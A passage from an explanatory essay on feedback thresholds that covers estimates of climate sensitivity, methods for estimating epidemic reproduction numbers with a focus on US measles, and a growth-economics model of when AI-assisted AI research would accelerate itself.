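Researchers measured the effect by giving six atmosphere models the observed history of sea temperatures and sea ice while holding greenhouse gases and aerosols fixed. The models had sensitivities between 1.6 and 2.1°C. With their own simulated oceans and quadrupled carbon dioxide, the same models had sensitivities between 2.4 and 4.6°C. The average difference in L between the two experiments was 0.6 W/m² per degree. Sherwood and colleagues adopted 0.5, with a 5–95% range from 0 to 1.0, because six models is a small sample and the predicted long-term pattern could be wrong.

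Before the correction, the sensitivity that best fitted the historical record was 2.5°C, which corresponds to an L of 1.6. Subtracting 0.5 lowers L to 1.1 and raises the sensitivity to 3.6°C. The full calculation gives 3.8°C. With the correction, the historical record also sets almost no upper limit on sensitivity, because a large pattern effect could reconcile even a very high sensitivity with the modest warming so far.

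Chance also contributes to the pattern. In one study, researchers ran the same climate model a hundred times over the historical period with the same forcing, so only natural variability differed between the runs. The inferred values of L still spanned a range of 0.5 W/m² per degree. The real climate has had only one history, so an estimate of L based on it could be off by a similar amount even if every measurement were exact.

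### The last ice age and other past climates

Past climates offer much larger temperature changes. The best-studied cold period is the Last Glacial Maximum, the peak of the last ice age about 20,000 years ago. Such periods were stable for centuries or longer, so the oceans had time to adjust and the heat uptake N drops out of the calculation. L is then the forcing divided by the temperature change.

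Researchers measure past carbon dioxide and methane levels in air bubbles from ice cores, which go back 800,000 years. They infer temperature from indirect evidence, such as the chemistry of sea-floor sediments. They also have to decide what counts as forcing. Over thousands of years, growing ice sheets are a feedback on cooling. But the sensitivity Sherwood and colleagues estimate excludes such slow changes, so they count the sunlight reflected by the ice sheets as part of the forcing. The effects of vegetation and dust need similar treatment.

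Ice-age cooling is evidence against high sensitivities, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the total forcing was −7 W/m² and the planet was 5°C colder. L would then be 1.4 and the sensitivity 2.9°C. If the sensitivity were 6°C, L would be only 0.67, and the same forcing would have cooled the planet by 10.5°C. Aerosols may have cancelled much of the forcing since the nineteenth century, but in the ice age lower greenhouse gas levels and larger ice sheets both cooled the planet, so the net forcing was well below zero. Sherwood and colleagues regard the amount of ice-age cooling as strong evidence, and the strongest they have, against a sensitivity above 4.5°C.

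The weak point is applying feedback estimates from a cold climate to a warming one. Feedbacks may have had a different strength when ice covered much of North America and Europe, and the cooling had a different geographical pattern from the warming. Sherwood and colleagues allowed for the difference in climate state, but not for the effect of the pattern in past climates, because they had no reliable maps of past temperature.

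### Emergent constraints

The fourth method uses the disagreement between climate models. Suppose the models whose low clouds thin most in warm years also have the highest sensitivities. A researcher can plot each model's sensitivity against its cloud thinning, fit a line through the points, and use the thinning observed in real clouds to estimate the real climate's sensitivity from that line. Climate scientists call such a relationship an emergent constraint because it appears only when many models are compared.

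Sherwood and colleagues recalculated 17 published constraints on climate sensitivity, using the same method for each. The constraints drew on observations that included clouds, humidity, rainfall and the size of the seasonal temperature cycle. The resulting sensitivities ranged from 2.8 to about 4.1°C, with an average of 3.6°C.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing a few dozen related models on many possible observables will produce some correlations by chance, and researchers may choose the details of an observable to strengthen the correlation. When one group tested five constraints that had worked in earlier generations of models on a newer generation, four had no predictive skill. The method also assumes that the real climate follows the same relationship as the models, which fails if all the models share an error. For these reasons, Sherwood and colleagues left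 emergent constraints out of their main calculation.

Researchers have since found the pattern effect in estimates based on recent warming too. Many have used the observed warming since about 1980 to estimate the transient climate response, the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles if it rises by 1% a year. This is lower than the long-run sensitivity because the oceans are still taking up heat. Almost all of these studies excluded the fastest-warming models and put the upper limit below 2.4°C. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that natural variability had held down the recent trend. After they filtered it out and added satellite data on the planet's energy imbalance, they estimated a range of 1.9 to 2.6°C.

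### Combining the evidence

Sherwood and colleagues combined the first three methods with Bayes's rule. They took the probability of each possible value of L according to the process evidence, then multiplied it by how likely the historical record would be if that value were true and by how likely the evidence from past climates would be. A value that fits one kind of evidence badly loses most of its probability, even if it fits the other two well.

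Estimates that constrain sensitivity in different ways can combine to give a narrower range than either gives alone. If one line of evidence showed that sensitivity was above 3°C and another that it was between 0 and 4°C, the combined range would be 3 to 4°C. Similarly, the historical record sets almost no upper limit on sensitivity, but evidence from an ice age mostly rules out high values, so together they can produce a useful range.

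The result was a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The 66% range corresponds to a feedback factor f between about 0.52 and 0.68. The process evidence alone had given 2.3 to 4.6°C. When the researchers varied their assumptions, including the starting probabilities that Bayes's rule requires, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the lines of evidence have independent errors. If two estimates of L each have a standard deviation of 0.4 and their errors are independent, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4/√2, or 0.28. If both contain the same error, the second estimate adds no information and the true standard deviation is still 0.4, but multiplying still gives 0.28.

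The three lines of evidence have different main weaknesses. For example, learning the true strength of aerosol forcing would not change how researchers interpret ice-age temperatures. But researchers use climate models to interpret all three lines, such as when they correct the historical record for the pattern effect or allow for different feedbacks in a colder world. Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the models could affect several lines at once.

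For the Sixth Assessment Report (2021), IPCC scientists weighed the same kinds of evidence and added emergent constraints as a fourth line. They used expert judgement to assess how far the lines supported one another, whereas Sherwood and colleagues had used a single Bayesian calculation. Their best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The likely range was narrower than the old one of 1.5 to 4.5°C, mostly because the lower end rose.

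### The dispute since 2025

Several newer studies suggest that the IPCC's best estimate is somewhat low. The competing central estimates range from about 2.5 to 5°C, or an f of about 0.5 to 0.75, and none is close to the runaway threshold.

Myhre's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* summarises a 2025 study in *Science* that used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2023. The planet's energy imbalance is the sunlight it absorbs minus the heat it emits, and both have been rising. Climate models with sensitivities below 2.5°C failed to match the two trends together, mainly because their absorbed sunlight increased too little. Many high-sensitivity models did better. Gyuleva and colleagues explain that a sensitive model warms faster and loses more ice and cloud, so it absorbs more sunlight, while its warmer surface also emits more heat. Models with quite different sensitivities can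 therefore produce similar total imbalances but differ in how much sunlight they absorb and how much heat they emit.

The result is evidence against low-sensitivity models, but weaker evidence against low sensitivity itself. Myhre lists a likely decline in aerosols among the reasons for the rise in absorbed sunlight. A model could fail the test because its aerosols changed too little, even if its feedbacks were right. Twenty-three years is also a short record for separating feedback from natural variability.

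A second study, *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity* (Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi, 2026), revises the figure for cloud feedback, the largest source of uncertainty in the process estimate. The researchers used about twenty years of satellite data to estimate how clouds respond to conditions such as surface temperature, humidity and wind. They then applied these relationships to the conditions that climate models predict after a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. To test the method, they predicted the cloud feedback of 16 models from each model's own historical simulation, and the predictions correlated well with the models' actual values (0.82). For the real climate, they found a cloud feedback of 0.64 ± 0.32 W/m² per degree (90% range), compared with 0.45 ± 0.54 from Sherwood and colleagues.

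The effect on estimated sensitivity depends heavily on how the cloud value is used. When Wilson Kemsley and colleagues put their value into Sherwood's framework, the central estimate rose from 3.1 to 3.35°C. When they instead used the relationship between cloud feedback and sensitivity across climate models, they got 3.7°C from 46 models, and 4.6 or 4.9°C, depending on the statistical method, from the 16 models with more detailed cloud data. The 16 models' own sensitivities were unusually high, averaging 4.1°C. The 3.35°C estimate seems the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on which models were available and it also uses the historical and ice-age evidence.

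The new cloud estimate is much more precise than the old one, but the 90% range for sensitivity in the same calculation widened slightly, from 2.3–4.7°C to 2.5–5.0°C, because the stronger cloud feedback also raised f.

In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) compared the size and trend of the imbalance in satellite data for 2001–2025 with those in 239 simulations from 30 models. Many models don't conserve energy exactly. In simulations of a stable climate, where the imbalance should be close to zero, it ranged from about −3 to more than 4 W/m², so the researchers subtracted each model's error before comparing. Thirteen of the 30 models then matched the observed average imbalance, and models with sensitivities of 3 to 5°C fitted best. Most models underestimated the upward trend, though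 the difference was just within the uncertainty.

The "moderate" range is still centred above the IPCC's 3°C. The finding agrees with Myhre's in disfavouring low-sensitivity models, but it gives less support to models with sensitivities above 5°C. The two studies are not independent evidence, because both use data from the CERES satellite programme. Both also compare the observed imbalance with the imbalance in models whose aerosol forcing may be wrong. In the energy budget, N equals F − L × ΔT, so too much aerosol cooling in a model can offset too high a sensitivity and still produce the right imbalance.

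Vincent Cooper and colleagues have re-examined the ice age using better maps of past temperature, which let them include the pattern effect that Sherwood and colleagues had to leave out. In his abstract for the EGU session, Cooper reports that cloud feedbacks strongly amplified temperature changes in past climates, and that this helps to limit how high modern sensitivity can be. If feedbacks were stronger in the ice age than they will be under present-day warming, part of the ice-age cooling came from that extra amplification, and a lower modern sensitivity is enough to explain the rest. Cooper's argument therefore points in the opposite direction from the satellite and cloud studies on the upper end of the range, which the historical record does little to constrain.

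## The reproduction number and how epidemiologists estimate it

Epidemiologists have better data than climate scientists do. They can study separate infections, many with an approximate date and some with a known source, and they can compare many epidemics, while climate scientists have only one modern warming to study. Epidemiologists still have to infer the reproduction number, because they rarely observe transmission as it happens. Their estimates depend on how long one infection takes to cause the next and on how completely health services count cases.

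### How an outbreak runs out of people

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections per infection when everyone is susceptible. Rt is the same average at time t, when some people may be immune and others may have changed their behaviour. In *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) write the effect of immunity as Rt = R0 × S, where S is the share of the population still susceptible. This holds if people mix at random and have as many contacts as before.

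An outbreak with R0 = 2 therefore stops growing when half the population is immune. Each infected person still has enough contact to infect two others, but on average one of the two is immune. In general, growth stops when the immune share reaches 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026) gives an R0 of 12 to 18 for measles, which puts the threshold between 92 and 94%. The usual target is to vaccinate 95% of people. Two doses prevent infection in about 97% of recipients, so 95% coverage makes about 92% of people immune, which is just enough if R0 is 12 and too little if it is 18.

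An outbreak continues after enough people have been infected to reach the herd immunity threshold. The number of people currently infected is near its peak at that point, and each of them still infects almost one other person. With R0 = 2 and no intervention, about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease, although the number of current infections starts to fall once 50% have caught it.

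The final total follows from a short argument. Suppose a share z of the population eventually becomes infected. If everyone had stayed susceptible, these people would have passed on R0 × z infections per head of the population. When the infections land at random, the chance that a given person receives none is e^(−R0 × z), where e is about 2.718. The people who receive none are the ones who escape, so

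1 − z = e^(−R0 × z)

For R0 = 2, z = 0.8 is very nearly the solution, because e^(−1.6) is about 0.20, which matches 1 − z. At the end of the outbreak, Rt is about 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

| R0 | Immune share at which growth stops | Share that eventually catches the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

Real outbreaks usually infect fewer people than the last column suggests. People avoid contact when a disease spreads, and those with the most contacts tend to catch it first, so the people most able to spread it are removed early. Vaccination before an outbreak also prevents more infections than the same level of immunity acquired through infection during it. If half the population is immune before a disease with R0 = 2 arrives, there is no large outbreak.

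### Groups that sustain an outbreak only together

A single R0 is harder to define when people differ in how many others they infect. Odo Diekmann and colleagues solved this problem in 1990 with the next-generation matrix, a table that shows, for each group, how many people one infected member infects in that group and in every other group. Here is an invented example with two groups.

| | Children infected | Adults infected |
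|---|---|---|
| By one infected child | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| By one infected adult | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If children met only children, each infected child would infect 0.8 others and the disease would die out. If adults met only adults, each infected adult would infect 0.5 others and it would die out faster. If the groups mix, and 100 children and 100 adults are infected at the start, the children infect 80 children and 60 adults, and the adults infect 30 children and 50 adults. The next generation therefore has 110 infected people in each group, and every later generation is 1.1 times as large as the one before. R0 for the whole population is this steady multiplier, the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix.

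If the outbreak instead starts with 100 infected children and no infected adults, the multiplier takes a few generations to appear. The totals for the next three generations are 140, 160 and 177, which are increases of 40%, 14% and 11%.

Averaging over the population can put the reproduction number on the wrong side of 1. If an infected child infects 1.4 people in total, an infected adult infects 0.8, and adults are three-quarters of the population, the population average is 0.95, which suggests that the disease will die out. The average should instead weight each group by its share of infections. If half of the infections are in children, that average is 1.1, and the epidemic grows.

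*The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* extends the same approach to Rt. It multiplies the dominant eigenvalue of a contact matrix by the probability that a contact transmits the disease, and both can change over time.

### The same growth rate, different values of R

R measures how much an outbreak multiplies per generation, so its growth over time also depends on how long a generation takes. With R = 2, an outbreak grows sixteenfold in 12 days if a generation takes 3 days, but only doubles if a generation takes 12 days. *A practical generation interval based approach to inferring the strength of epidemics* therefore distinguishes an epidemic's strength, R, from its speed, the growth rate. Researchers can often estimate the speed directly from case counts, but they need R to know how much transmission they have to prevent.

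The two are linked by the generation time, T, and by how much it varies from one transmission to another. Suppose infections grow at a rate g per day. Infections a days ago were then e^(−g × a) times as numerous as today's. Today's infections equal R times the past infections, with each past day weighted by how often a generation takes that long. Dividing by today's infections gives

1 = R × the average of e^(−g × a)

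Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, studied what this relation implies when the only direct evidence is a growth rate. In an outbreak where cases double every 3 days, g is 0.23 per day. Suppose the mean generation time, T, is 5 days. If every generation takes exactly 5 days, cases double 5/3 times per generation, and R is 2^(5/3), or 3.2. If generation times follow an exponential distribution, in which short intervals are the most common and a few are very long, the relation simplifies to R = 1 + g × T, which gives 2.2.

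For many distributions between these two, the mathematics magazine Plus gives the formula R = (1 + v × g × T)^(1/v), where v is the square of the standard deviation divided by the square of the mean.

| Variation in generation times | R | Transmission to prevent before growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 69% |
| Standard deviation half the mean | 2.8 | 64% |
| Standard deviation equal to the mean (exponential) | 2.2 | 54% |

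Variation in generation times lowers the estimate of R because fast transmissions start new chains early and contribute disproportionately to growth. A smaller R is then enough to explain the same doubling time. Wallinga and Lipsitch show that, for a given growth rate and mean generation time, R is highest when all generation times are equal.

The mean generation time matters at least as much. If every generation lasts 7 days instead of 5, the same doubling time implies an R of 5.0. In simulations, Gostic and colleagues found that assuming too long a mean pushes the estimate of R away from 1, while assuming too short a mean pulls it towards 1. The error is smallest near the threshold of R = 1. When cases are neither growing nor shrinking, R is 1 whatever the generation time, so getting that time wrong rarely puts the estimate on the wrong side of 1.

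Generation times are hard to measure because the intervals that contact tracers record depend on the course of the epidemic. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish the intervals that a model needs from those that tracers find by looking forward from a source or backward from a new case. Suppose half of all transmissions happen after 2 days and half after 8 days, so the true mean is 5 days. If cases double every 3 days, four times as many people became infected 2 days ago as 8 days ago. Tracers who work backward from today's cases will therefore find four 2-day intervals for every 8-day one, with a mean of 3.2 days. Using these traced intervals would give an R of 1.9 instead of the correct 2.5.

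Many researchers use the serial interval in place of the generation time because symptoms are easier to date than infections. The serial interval is the time between the start of symptoms in one person and in the person they infect. Gostic and colleagues note that it has the same mean as the generation time but usually a different variance. For COVID-19, serial intervals can even be negative, since some people develop symptoms before the person who infected them. Control measures can also change the generation time. For example, isolating people late in their illness removes the longest intervals, so an estimate from one phase of an epidemic may not apply to the next.

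### Estimating Rt from dated cases

Estimating R from a growth rate gives one value for a whole period, but two widely used methods give a value for each day. The older one, which Jacco Wallinga and Peter Teunis published in 2004, reconstructs who probably infected whom from dates alone.

Suppose someone falls ill on day 10, and the only possible sources fell ill on day 0 and day 4. If 6-day intervals are three times as common as 10-day intervals, the method assigns 0.75 of the new infection to the day-4 case and 0.25 to the day-0 case. The researcher repeats this for every case and adds up the fractions each earlier case received. Each sum estimates how many people that case infected, and the average of these sums for everyone who fell ill on the same day is that day's R.

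Cori, Ferguson and colleagues (2013) presented the second method in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics*. The method estimates Rt by dividing today's infections by the number that would have occurred if R were 1. Suppose 20% of transmissions happen after one day, 50% after two and 30% after three, and there were 150 infections yesterday, 120 two days ago and 100 three days ago. With R = 1, today's total would be 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 100, or 120. If the actual total is 150, Rt is 150/120, or 1.25. Rt is above 1 even though today's count is the same as yesterday's, because most of today's infections came from the smaller numbers infected on earlier days.

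Daily counts are noisy, so users of this method normally assume R is constant over a window, such as a week, and pool the data within it. They move the window forward one day at a time to get a new estimate for each day. A longer window reduces the noise but blurs sudden changes in R.

The Cori method estimates transmission on a given day, while Wallinga and Teunis's method estimates how many others each person infected that day will go on to infect, on average. The difference matters when researchers judge a policy. If a lockdown reduces R from 2.0 to 0.8 overnight, people infected the day before will do most of their transmitting under lockdown, so Wallinga and Teunis's estimate for them is already close to 0.8. Anyone who reads it as a measure of transmission on that day would conclude that transmission fell before the lockdown began. Moving Wallinga and Teunis's estimates later by one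 mean generation time removes most of the discrepancy.

Gostic and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated epidemic in which the basic reproduction number started at 2.0, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 1.15. When every infection was recorded on the day it happened, the Cori method tracked the sudden changes accurately. Wallinga and Teunis's method gave values that were too low at the end of the series, because the latest cases had not yet had time to infect anyone. Cauchemez, Boëlle and colleagues (2006), in *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS*, note that earlier researchers estimated R only for periods whose secondary cases had all been detected, and offer a method for monitoring it during an outbreak. The Cori method's early estimates are often too high, because infections from before the first recorded day are missing from the denominator.

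A third method, which Luís Bettencourt and Ruy Ribeiro published in 2008, estimates R from day-to-day growth and implicitly assumes that generation times are exponentially distributed. In the simulation, generation times had a mean of 8 days and varied less than an exponential distribution would. If such an epidemic had an R of 2.0, applying R = 1 + g × T to its growth would give only 1.8. Gostic and colleagues advise against using the method in its current form.

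### Chains and clusters

Contact tracing comes closest to observing R directly, since tracers can count the people each case infected. *A susceptible cluster in a religious camp allowed 2018–2019 measles outbreak* (Kobayashi and Nishiura, 2026) analyses an outbreak of 62 measles cases in Japan that began at a youth camp. The first patient infected 28 people at the camp and two at home. The other 61 people all caught measles from someone in the outbreak, so each case infected an average of 0.98 people (61/62), although the first patient caused almost half of the infections.

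In a finished outbreak that began with one case, the average number of people each case infected is always below 1, however contagious the disease, because every case except the first was infected by another case in the outbreak. The same accounting gives an estimate of R when outside cases keep arriving. Each case that health officials do not classify as imported must have caught the disease from another case in the country, so R is 1 minus the imported share of cases. Gastañaduy, Paul and colleagues used this method, the first of four, in *Assessment of the status of measles elimination in the United States, 2001-2014*.

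Mathis, Clemmons and colleagues extended that work to 2019 in *Maintenance of Measles Elimination Status in the United States for 20 Years*. The United States recorded 3,873 measles cases from 2001 to 2019, of which 747 were imported, so the simple method gives R = 1 − 747/3,873, or 0.81.

Mathis and colleagues used cluster sizes and obtained 0.78. The 3,873 cases fell into 872 clusters, or 4.4 cases per cluster. Setting this equal to the average outbreak size, 1/(1 − R), again gives 0.78. The simple method gives a higher number because at least 125 clusters had no identified import. Mathis and colleagues also applied Wallinga and Teunis's method, with a mean serial interval of 11.1 days, and got 0.74. The three results do little to confirm one another because they all use the same case records, and the first two are almost the same calculation.

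Cluster sizes can also be used to measure superspreading, in which a few people cause most of the infections. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith showed how to estimate it together with R, without tracing individual contacts. Their measure is a dispersion parameter, which is small when some cases infect far more people than others. Mathis and colleagues estimated it at 0.28 for measles in the United States. With R = 0.78, this implies that 69% of cases infect nobody, compared with 46% if everyone were equally infectious and had equal opportunity to transmit. In the data, 69% of clusters consisted of a single case, and seven outbreaks contained almost half of all cases.

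Superspreading makes R harder to estimate from a small number of clusters, because the average depends on whether they include one of the rare large outbreaks. Mathis and colleagues estimated a higher R in later years, which could mean that unvaccinated communities had grown. They note that imported cases may instead have reached such communities more often by chance.

The method depends on knowing where one cluster ends and another begins. If health officials combine two separate introductions into one cluster, they overestimate R, and if they fail to connect cases in the same chain, they underestimate it. In the New York outbreaks of 2018–2019, they could not identify the direct source of 51% of cases. The outbreaks involved 18 importations and 1,105 cases, so the accounting average is 0.98. Daily estimates of R reached 6.2 in the first week, averaged 2.0 over the next two weeks and then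 stayed around 1 for ten months.

Virus genomes can help separate the chains. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution* (Tran-Kiem and Bedford, 2024) estimates R and how much transmission varies between cases from clusters of identical genetic sequences. For measles, however, the short stretch of genome that laboratories usually sequence changes too little for this. Mathis and colleagues found the same sequence in 14 of the 15 sequenced importations connected with the New York outbreaks, so identical sequences in two patients did not show that both belonged to one chain.

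### Delays, testing and imported cases

All of these methods need the dates of infections, but health services record tests, hospital admissions and deaths, which come later. Today's case count reflects transmission a week or more ago. The most recent counts are also incomplete. Suppose infections are constant at 100 a day, so R is 1, but only 60 of the latest day's infections have entered the database. The Cori method then gives an R of 0.6 for that day, and the epidemic appears to be shrinking fast. Researchers can estimate the missing cases from past reporting delays, or leave out the last few days.

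Reconstructing the dates of infection can introduce new errors. Varying delays spread the infections of a single day over many days of reports, and subtracting a typical random delay from each report spreads them out again. A sudden fall in transmission then looks gradual and seems to begin too early. Gostic and colleagues got better results by shifting the whole curve back by the average delay, and better still by deconvolution, which means finding the infection curve that would produce the observed reports after the known delays. Deconvolution works well only with the right delay distribution. The errors are larger for deaths than for cases because the delay before death is longer and more variable.

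Estimates of R can still be correct when cases are missed, as long as the share detected stays constant. If a health service detects 10% of infections throughout, both the numerator and the denominator are a tenth of their true size, so their ratio is correct. A change in detection distorts the estimate. If infections are constant at 1,000 per generation and detection rises from 10% to 20%, reported cases double from 100 to 200, and R appears to be 2 for one generation. The estimate returns to 1 once detection settles at the new level. Even steady underreporting makes the results look too certain, because the standard methods calculate error ranges as if every infection had been recorded.

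Counting imported cases as local ones makes estimates of R too high, and this error can last indefinitely. Suppose a region has 100 cases in every generation, of which 40 caught the disease elsewhere. Each generation of 100 cases then infects only 60 people locally, so R is 0.6, and the disease would disappear if travel stopped. If the health service counts all 100 as local, R appears to be 1. Gostic and colleagues note that all three methods they tested can allow for imported cases, but only when someone has identified them. They expect inaccurate estimates where a large proportion of transmission happens outside the population, as it does at the beginning and end of many epidemics.

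### Comparing estimators

*A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field following a three-day workshop of researchers and public health officials. It lists nine current software packages for estimating Rt, many of which address reporting delays and noisy counts. In 2023, Brockhaus and colleagues compared eight estimation approaches on COVID-19 data from Germany and found that the estimates differed substantially, mostly because the approaches assumed different generation times and used smoothing windows of different lengths. Some teams also revised their real-time estimates considerably as later data arrived.

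Workshop participants found that packages also differed in which day was the first of an outbreak, and that some assigned each estimate to the middle of the smoothing window without clear documentation. Two packages can therefore produce the same curve a few days apart.

Some researchers recommend using several estimators together, as forecasters do. Agreement between the estimators would be reassuring only to the extent that they are independent, and at least two of the nine packages use the Cori method internally.

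Epidemiologists have no agreed way to decide which estimator is most accurate, because nobody observes the true Rt in a real epidemic. Milando and colleagues suggest using each estimate to forecast infections one generation ahead and scoring the forecast. This would expose estimators that react too slowly or too strongly to recent data, but it would be a weaker test of whether the Rt values are correct. If a researcher assumes a generation time of 7 days when the true value is 5, the estimate of Rt will be wrong, but a forecast that uses the same assumption will still reproduce the observed growth rate and may predict the next cases well.

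### Measles near the threshold

Measles in the United States has recently moved close enough to R = 1 for these problems to matter. The country lost its measles elimination status on 17 November 2026, after 26 years, according to PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?* (2026). Health authorities consider measles eliminated if no chain of transmission lasts 12 months or more. This definition sets no threshold for R, but a chain is much more likely to last that long when R is close to 1. Mathis and colleagues had warned that this could happen if control measures were just strong enough to hold R near 1 but too weak to end transmission.

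Michaud reports 5,412 cases from January 2025 to 13 November 2026. About 40% of cases were imported in 2001–2011, 10% in 2025 and 4% in 2026, so the simple accounting method gives an R of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.96. The upward trend is clear, but the last value is less informative than it looks, because the method cannot give a number above 1, even during a growing epidemic, and is very sensitive to missed imports. At R = 0.96, each imported case leads to 25 cases on average, including itself. If health officials missed half of the imports, the true share would be 8%, R would be 0.92 and the average would be 12.5. Near R = 1, small errors in R cause large errors in this average, for the same reason as in the climate formula.

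A letter in *The Lancet* instead estimated R from daily case counts. The estimate was above 1 on 285 of 376 days (76%), according to CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026). That is good evidence of sustained transmission, although a count of days does not show how far above 1 the estimates were. Imported cases could also have pushed the estimate above 1 on some days. If 10% of cases were imported, a method that treated every case as local would estimate R at 1.06 when its true value was 0.95.

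A third approach estimates R from immunity, without case counts. *The hidden map of measles risk* (Springer Nature Communities, 2026), by the disease ecologist Ana Bento, describes research that she and Siyu Chen published in *Nature Medicine*. They combined vaccination data for more than 50,000 schools and 3,000 counties with a model of how children mix. The average R for schools passed 1 in 2022–2023 and has since risen to about 1.2, while the estimates for counties stayed below 1. Bento says that the susceptible share of the population has grown from about 5% to between 8 and 10% since the COVID-19 pandemic. Multiplying these shares by an R0 of 15 gives an increase in R from 0.75 to between 1.2 and 1.5.

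School-level and county-level data give different results because county averages hide small groups of unvaccinated children. In Bento's illustration, vaccination coverage is 30% in a school with 40 pupils, but 95% in its district and 96.6% in its county. Connections between groups also affect the results, as in the two-group matrix. When the researchers allowed for school districts that cross county borders, 21 of Minnesota's 87 counties and 26 of Texas's 254 moved above the threshold because of their neighbours.

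Bento and Chen checked the model against seven outbreaks between 2017 and 2026. The school-level estimates placed all seven starting points in the top 10% for risk, while the district-level estimates placed six there and the county-level estimates three. This supports using finer data, but seven outbreaks are a small test, and 10% of 50,000 schools is 5,000 schools, most of which had no outbreak. The data also leave out homeschooled children, who Bento says are concentrated in the communities at greatest risk.

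Measles can't have spread across the country at the average R of 1.2 estimated for schools. January 2025 to mid-November 2026 covers about 61 generations of measles at 11 days each, and a steady R of 1.2 would have multiplied new infections by about 70,000 over that period. Recorded cases rose from 2,288 in 2025 to about 3,100 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, so R must have averaged close to 1. The school estimates describe what could happen after measles enters a school and before anyone responds. Most schools never have a case, and where an outbreak starts, it slows as susceptible children become infected, parents keep children at home or health officials vaccinate contacts.

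## When AI-assisted AI research would speed itself up

Economists have no record of which AI improvements led to which, so they start with a model of how research effort turns into progress and work out when that progress would accelerate by itself.

### The premise missing from Good's argument

The argument for a runaway goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

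The conclusion needs a further premise about how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. One version of the missing premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

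In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and gives arguments for low and high values. The argument for low returns is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance. If performance is the natural logarithm of the work invested, 1,000 units of work give a performance of 6.908. Adding 6.908 units to the work raises performance only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. The argument for high returns is that human evolution did not need exponentially longer to produce each substantial gain in intelligence. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or bigger brains, as an AI system could in its own hardware and algorithms.

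These arguments rely on computer science and evolution in general, so they give little idea of how fast AI research gets harder. A model from growth economics represents this rate as a parameter that researchers can try to estimate.

### How research effort turns into progress

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it is

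dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its speed of increase, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ describes crowding. When more people work at the same time, some duplicate one another's work, so doubling the staff less than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff multiplies the speed by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. If λ is 1, there is no crowding.

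The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is above 0, the same staff achieve a lower growth rate as A rises. With β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

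The growth rate holds steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. So if the staff grows by 1 per cent a year, efficiency can grow steadily by λ/β per cent a year. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, ρ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, ρ is 1.5, and permanently doubling research effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A in the growth formula gives

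g = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ/β is greater than 1, because more AI researchers then speed up progress by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. If λ/β is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. The table starts with a doubling time of 12 months and uses λ = 0.6 throughout. In the rows without feedback, research labour stays at its initial level.

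| | Length of the first six doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.4, AI labour (ρ = 1.5) | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9, 6.0 | 4.4 years |
| β = 0.4, no feedback | 12, 15.8, 20.9, 27.6, 36.4, 48 | 13.4 years |
| β = 0.8, AI labour (ρ = 0.75) | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9, 24 | 8.7 years |
| β = 0.8, no feedback | 12, 20.9, 36.4, 63.3, 110, 192 | 36 years |

With β = 0.8, the loop is below the threshold, so each doubling takes longer than the last. But a 64-fold improvement still takes under nine years, compared with 36 years without the feedback.

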